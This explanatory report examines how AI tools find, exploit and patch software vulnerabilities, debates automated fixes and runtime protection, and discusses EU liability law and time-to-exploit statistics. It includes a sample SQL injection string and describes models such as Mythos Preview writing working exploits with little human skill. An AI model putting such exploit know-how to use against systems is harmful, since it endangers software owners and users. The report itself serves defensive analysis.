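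Google's CodeMender goes further by looking for the root cause of a flaw with a debugger and other tools, including fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs), according to tl;dr sec's autumn 2025 newsletter *OpenAI & DeepMind's AI Security Agents*. It also critiques its own patches, which helps it avoid breaking existing features. A critique could catch the O'Brien mistake if it covers names with apostrophes. By then, CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. These fixes show that AI can write patches that maintainers of real software accept, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many patches were rejected.

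### Should developers just accept them?

Williams has expressed more confidence in AI-written repairs than his company, Contrast, does in its instructions to customers. In 2025 he told TechNadu that developers receive a finished pull request and "all they have to do is accept it", which reduces security work to a few clicks a month. Contrast's setup guide tells customers to always review and test the pull requests before merging them, and its terms say that use of SmartFix is "entirely at your own risk".

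In April 2026, Williams told Techstrong TV that people accept AI for finding vulnerabilities far more readily than for fixing them. He called it "kind of crazy" that security staff are uncomfortable with AI-written fixes even where developers use AI to write the application. He told TechNadu in 2026 that high-confidence findings could safely be fixed automatically once a company feeds its confirmed and rejected findings back into the system.

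Lindner, writing for Contrast Security, warns that automatically applying fixes to false findings will break working features, and he wants a person to validate, test and approve each fix. This mostly fits with what Williams said in 2026, because Lindner is worried about AI scanners whose findings were often false even after a jury of models had checked them, while Williams is talking about findings backed by runtime evidence. Williams doesn't mention that a correct finding can still get a bad patch. For example, a sensor can prove that the order search is unsafe without showing whether the new code can find O'Brien.

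Forrester's *The Future Of AppSec May Be Autonomous* also identifies trust as the biggest barrier to adopting AI in application security. The research firm based this finding on answers from 31 vendors, so it reflects what sellers think is holding their customers back. The features customers use most are modest ones, such as summarising data and recommending responses.

Williams has a point about consistency, since a company that merges AI-written features after review has little reason to refuse AI-written fixes on the same terms. But refusing to merge fixes without review is reasonable, given that three in four patches failed in the March study. A failed security patch is also usually harder to notice than a broken feature, because it can look fine until someone attacks it.

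Reviewing AI-written fixes takes time, however. If a company has 300 applications, each with 17 new vulnerabilities a month, and AI writes a pull request for every one, the company will have 5,100 pull requests to review each month. At half an hour each, the time Contrast allows for triaging a finding, that would occupy about 15 people full-time. Companies will therefore want to merge some fixes automatically, and it makes sense to start with simple, repetitive repairs that they can test thoroughly, like the one-line change to the shop's query.

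### Using AI to prevent vulnerabilities

Williams would rather not have the 5,100 vulnerabilities to begin with. He told TechNadu that using AI for triage was throwing new technology at "yesterday's problem", and on Techstrong TV he called the industry's focus on finding and fixing a failure of imagination. He wants AI to do work that security teams have always known they should do but never had enough experts for:

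- Threat modelling means working out what an attacker might try, ideally before anyone writes the code.
- Security architecture means choosing a design that rules out whole classes of flaws, so that each developer doesn't have to avoid them separately.
- An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the finished software is secure.

He expects these to become part of "dark software factories", in which AI takes a specification, works for a few hours without humans and delivers a complete, tested application. He said such factories don't fully exist yet. The published notes for his Cybersecurity Today interview also include feedback loops and runtime monitoring in the design.

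For the shop, an AI threat model might identify two dangers in the order search, and the specification would then include a design rule for each:

| Threat | Design rule | Evidence for the assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text becomes part of a database command | One shared component runs every query and always sends values separately | The build fails if any other code contacts the database directly, and attack strings return no orders in tests |
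| A customer opens the staff search | Every page refuses access unless its code names a permitted role | Tests request the page as a customer, a logged-out visitor and a member of staff, and only staff get in |

The first rule protects every later page that uses the database, whereas a patch protects only the page where someone found the flaw. The second rule deals with broken access control, which is easier to test for here because the specification defines who should see what.

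The assurance case depends on a complete list of threats. If the model leaves out the possibility that a dishonest employee could download every order, no test will cover it and the case will still look complete. The risk is greater if the same model writes the threat list, the code and the tests, because it may miss the same thing each time. A language model can also write a persuasive argument for a false conclusion, so the evidence needs to come from builds and tests that ordinary software runs.

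Some pieces of this already exist. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, OpenAI's Aardvark starts by writing a threat model of a project, but it then uses that threat model to look for bugs in existing code. CodeMender can rewrite code to use safer data structures and interfaces before anyone finds a flaw in it. Neither is evidence that AI-designed applications have fewer vulnerabilities, and Williams hasn't offered any.

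His emphasis has also shifted. In 2025 he told CoderLegion that people wrongly put more effort into the early stages of development, where they lack context and are overwhelmed by false positives, and that the answer was "in production". A year later he recommended work at the earliest stage. The two positions are compatible if developers use attacks on running applications to decide which threats to model, which is roughly what he means by a feedback loop. But a new application has no attack history, so its first threat model has to start from general knowledge or from similar software.

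### Will companies bother?

Williams doubts that many companies will do this by choice. On Techstrong TV he said the market doesn't demand security and the law requires very little, so companies focus on compliance. Asked what he would do with 25 years' hindsight, he joked that he would sell "a really dumb security product that checks a box", because such products have succeeded. He was much more hopeful about the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which he said "changes everything" by treating software like any other product.

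The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so as of 5 December it doesn't yet apply to any. When Reed Smith reviewed progress less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress.

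Williams describes the central change correctly. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a software maker can be liable for damage from a defect even if it wasn't at fault. This includes software used over the internet. Volunteers who give away open-source code outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product can be liable for that code's defects. This matters because third-party code accounts for 70% of long-standing critical security debt, according to Veracode figures that Contrast quotes.

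But "changes everything" is too strong for a typical business application. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Privacy breaches and purely financial losses don't create liability under it by themselves. If an attacker used the shop's SQL injection flaw to copy customers' names and addresses, those customers would have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules. The shop couldn't claim under the directive if the attacker wiped its sales records, but a customer whose family photos vanished from an online storage service might be able to.

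The directive could still make a backlog more expensive to ignore. Prighter's *Recital 31* reproduces a passage from a related EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which explains that a manufacturer could be liable for damage caused by its failure to provide security updates. Reed Smith also expects courts to order companies to disclose more evidence, and advises companies to find out now where they keep their design, testing and cybersecurity records. A company that had known about a critical flaw for 92 days might have to disclose the ticket showing this. An assurance case backed by test results would be much better evidence to disclose, which gives companies a commercial reason to do the design work Williams wants.

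## Attackers and defenders: who gains from AI

A slow repair does harm only if an attacker uses the flaw before it is fixed. Williams has commented three times on how AI affects this race between attackers and defenders. In Contrast Security's July 2025 press release, he said AI was making it "easier than ever for adversaries to launch targeted, viable attacks at scale". In April 2026 he told Techstrong TV that using AI to find vulnerabilities was real progress, but he suspected it wouldn't change very much at 40 or 50 times the cost of ordinary tools. In August he told Markovic that defenders had lost.

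The last two statements can both be true because they mostly concern different things. In April Williams was talking about the supply of newly discovered flaws. In August his evidence was that attackers turn vulnerabilities into working attacks within hours, while the average critical fix takes weeks or months. Attackers can be fast without discovering any flaws themselves, because when a software maker ships a security update, anyone can compare the old and new versions, work out what changed and attack customers who haven't updated. Aas (2026), of the Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, warns that language models make this quick even when the source code is secret.

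Still, Williams described the lost race as one to find each flaw before an attacker does, so he seems to have changed his mind at least about discovery.

### Why Williams expected little to change

Williams's April argument starts from the claim that known software flaws are a tiny fraction of a huge total, though he admitted that nobody can be sure. He reasoned that the search for flaws has depended on a "ragtag team of volunteer researchers" working in their free time.

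The comparison with Bitcoin mining explains why some flaws would remain even if searching became cheaper. Suppose a program has four flaws, which would cost $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 to find. A company willing to spend up to $1,000 per flaw finds the first two. If costs fall to a tenth, it also finds the third, but the fourth, at $10,000, is still too expensive.

Attackers don't need to find every vulnerability. Williams said states just need "an arsenal of exploitable vulnerabilities", and they can afford to pay for it. A company with 300 applications would have 6,600 serious flaws at Contrast's average of 22 per application, and an attacker may need only one to break in. High prices therefore limit defenders more than they limit a well-funded attacker, so the April forecast is less reassuring than it sounds.

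### What AI discovery costs

Anthropic published some costs on the day it announced Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

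At the $72 an hour Contrast assumes for an engineer, $20,000 pays for about seven weeks of work, so Williams's comparison with a human tester was reasonable. His comparison with conventional tools is less useful, because those tools don't find the same flaws. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw that every fuzzer had missed.

There were many more findings than his forecast implied. Anthropic reported that by 22 May about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, most of them within a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. About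 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic did not report a comparable check of the partners' findings.

It didn't say what those searches cost either, so the results can't disprove the multiple of 40 or 50. But prices have since fallen. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 60% less than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a further cut of 20%.

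*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this to the price of a new car dropping from $50,000 to $296 in two years. If the cost of finding vulnerabilities with AI fell at the same rate and ordinary tools stayed at the same price, Williams's multiple would shrink to 3 or 4 within a year. That cost may not fall as fast, because Epoch measured performance in mathematics, science and games, not security.

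Epoch's trend also applies only to a fixed level of performance. The flaws that Mythos Preview could find in April will soon be cheap to find, but harder ones may need the newest and most expensive model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the 271 were presumably already in the code during the earlier search, so this result supports the mining analogy more than the cost forecast.

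Williams was also right that the bottleneck would move to repair. Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source bugs to maintainers by 22 May, and 75 of them had patches. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Patches took two weeks on average, but that average can only include bugs already patched, so it will probably rise. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most of the bugs were still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing details.

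### Are attackers getting faster?

Time-to-exploit is the time from when a flaw is announced, or its patch is released, to the first attack that uses the flaw. It is negative if the attack comes first.

Two data series track time to exploit. One comes from Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant. Its latest figure is in Kutscher (2026), *M-Trends 2026*, and its earliest is in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The other comes from Zero Day Clock, a public website whose yearly averages appear in Gerlach (2026), *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*. For patching, CyberScoop reports figures from Verizon's 2026 breach report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations.

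| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Mandiant: mean time-to-exploit | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock: mean time-to-exploit | 2.3 years (2018) | −23 hours (part of 2026) |
| Verizon: median time to patch fully | 32 days (2025 report) | 43 days (2026 report) |
| Contrast: average time to fix a critical flaw | 84 days (2025 report) | 92 days (2026 report) |

Defenders are behind, but these figures don't show that AI is the reason. Mandiant's latest number is for 2025, and Kutscher says the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that Verizon's data also predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research.

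A negative average means that attackers often used flaws before a patch existed, so they must have found or bought them earlier. It isn't evidence that attackers exploit known flaws quickly. Faster patching wouldn't have helped the first victims.

Zero Day Clock's trend is much less reliable than it looks on the chart. The two series differ by a factor of about 13 for 2018. Jericho (2026), who works on a competing vulnerability database, points out in *Zero Day Clock* that the site defines its measure both as the time until someone attacks and as the time until an exploit becomes available. The site also counts from when a flaw gets an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which can be well after the real disclosure. Suppose a researcher announces a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 5 March and the CVE entry appears on 10 March. The true gap is four days, but the site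 would record minus five. For 2024 it counted 320 flaws exploited before disclosure, whereas Jericho's database has 89.

VulnCheck, one of the site's sources, has the same problem with dates. In its 2025 data, attackers had exploited nearly 30% of the flaws on or before the day of CVE publication, up from 24%. But VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that some of these flaws had already appeared in public advisories.

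Recent years also look worse because attacks that come long after disclosure haven't happened yet. This can make the average time from disclosure to exploitation negative, although Gerlach, who acknowledges the missing attacks, argues that it can't. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 10 days before disclosure and another 400 days after, the average is plus 195 days, but it is minus 10 until the second attack happens.

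Williams's comparison of hours with 92 days has another weakness. Time-to-exploit data cover shared software with CVE entries, such as libraries and operating systems. The shop's order search has no CVE entry, and nobody will publish a patch for attackers to study, so attackers have to find the flaw themselves. For code like this, how hard a flaw is to find matters more than how quickly attackers can exploit it.

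The better evidence for his August claim comes from tests of what the models can do. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning. These tests show that AI can remove much of the skilled work from an attack, but they don't measure how often criminals use it that way. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to Epoch data labelled "cyber incidents flat since Fable 5", which suggests there had been no surge by October. But four months is a short time, and Fable 5 diverts most cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

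### Contrast's own attack counts

Contrast Security's sensors should help here, because they record attacks on running applications. In 2025 the company reported that the average application was attacked every three minutes, or about 14,600 times a month. Its 2026 figure is one attack every four minutes, or 11,382 a month. Viable attacks, which reach a real vulnerability, fell from 81 a month to 42.

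The drop doesn't prove that applications got safer. Contrast may have measured different customers, and it changed how it described viable attacks. In 2025 it described them as "confirmed" attacks that "evade other defenses", and in 2026 as attempts that "reached and triggered real vulnerabilities in running code". The size of the 2026 sample is also unclear, since Contrast mentions thousands of applications on its web page, while Markovic mentions hundreds of thousands. The average application also had 27% fewer serious flaws for attackers to hit.

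But the figures don't show the growth in attacks one would expect from Williams's July 2025 statement. The share of attacks that were viable also fell, from about one in 180 to one in 271. That share should have risen if AI were making attacks more effective but not more numerous, because a well-informed attacker needs fewer attempts.

A viable attack also doesn't always lead to a breach. At 42 viable attacks per application a month, a company with 300 applications would face 12,600, and no company could survive that many break-ins every month. Contrast's sensors can block an attack as it reaches the flaw, and some of these attacks may do little harm even when they work. A count of successful break-ins, with and without runtime protection, would be much better evidence of whether attackers or defenders are winning.

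### Blocking attacks before the fix

Williams told Techstrong TV that companies should block attacks on their running software while they fix a flaw such as Log4Shell, which was found in 2021 in a widely used Java logging library. He called it "crazy" that people don't use runtime protection.

Suppose the shop knows its order search is unsafe, but the repair won't ship for three weeks. An attacker with a stolen staff password types `x' OR '1'='1` into the search. A sensor that tracks typed text could check where that text ended up in the query just before it runs. A name like `Smith` would stay inside the quotation marks, but the attacker's text has changed the command itself, so the sensor would block the query.

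A web application firewall sits in front of the application and inspects the request but not the query, so it can't reliably tell whether the text is dangerous. Williams told TechNadu that he doesn't think such firewalls protect modern software well enough.

The sensor doesn't fix the search. Staff who look for O'Brien will still get an error, because the apostrophe breaks the unsafe query.

It also can't stop an attack that looks like normal use. If a customer opens the staff search and types `Smith`, the query is ordinary, but the customer shouldn't have access to that search. Williams concedes that "there are no perfect automated defenses" against such business-logic flaws. His other examples include using a coupon several times and exceeding a transaction limit. Contrast shows teams which permission checks an application makes, but a person still has to notice that one is missing.

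Many attacks never touch a protected application, so a sensor in the shop's website would not detect them. According to Kutscher, of the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant identified, 32% began with an exploit and 11% with voice phishing. Some spies target routers and remote-access devices, which can't run ordinary security tools.

Williams said runtime protection would "prevent most exploits" but cited no test. The independent trial on OpenMRS tested only how well sensors find flaws, so it doesn't show how well they block attacks. A useful test would send known exploits, new variations and normal traffic to a protected application, then count the attacks that got through and the legitimate users blocked by mistake. Mistaken blocks affect whether companies turn blocking on at all. Alan Shimel, who interviewed Williams for Techstrong TV, recalled that customers of his former company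 wouldn't enable its intrusion prevention.

Cloudflare supports the general idea. It says some security teams now aim to patch within two hours after a flaw is published, which is impossible if testing takes a day. When it let a model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else. It recommends blocking access to the flaw and designing software so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. The shop could, for example, give its order search a database account that can't read payroll records. Cloudflare sells defences that sit in front of applications, which Williams considers too weak a position, so each company favours defending the place where its own product works.

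### The case for defenders

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect defenders to gain most from language models in the long run, as they did from fuzzers. When large-scale fuzzing began, people feared that attackers would use it to find flaws faster, and attackers did. But defenders now run fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects and fix what they find. The researchers expect developers to use language models similarly, catching bugs before they ship new code. They also warn that attackers could gain in the short term and that the transition may be "tumultuous".

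The comparison with fuzzers leaves out the work of writing exploits. A fuzzer finds an input that crashes a program, but an attacker then needs skill and often weeks of work to turn the crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview can also write the exploit. Language models can write patches too, which fuzzers can't, so both attackers and defenders get more help than they got from fuzzers.

Aas guesses that projects with enough money and motivation might remove as much as 95% of their vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. He reasons that any program has a finite number of vulnerabilities, so each good fix leaves one fewer. Nobody can check his guess directly, because nobody knows how many there were to begin with.

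This is more compatible with the mining analogy than it seems. The supply of Bitcoin is finite too, and the last coins are the hardest to mine. Williams used the analogy to argue that some flaws will always remain, but it also implies that each time defenders fix the flaws that are easiest to find, attackers have to work harder to find the rest.

But attackers can choose another target. Aas expects software whose owners can't or won't do this work to become trivial to attack. The company with 6,600 serious flaws would still have 330 after a 95% cut, about one per application. He therefore recommends checking all new code with AI, using safer programming languages and automating releases so that updates reach users quickly.

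The two sides assume different things about that last step. Anthropic expects developers to shorten their patch cycles, and points out that a recent Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Aas's best case also depends on users installing updates promptly. Williams assumes that repair will stay slow, because security teams are conservative and the market doesn't reward them for changing. Verizon's figures support his view so far. The median patch time rose from 32 days to 43, although most of the data predates the new tools.

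How quickly a vulnerability is fixed also depends on who has to act. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to companies fixing their own code. The shop can repair its order search as soon as its developers are ready. When the flaw is in an open-source library, a maintainer, often a volunteer, must first write a patch, and then every company that uses the library must install it.
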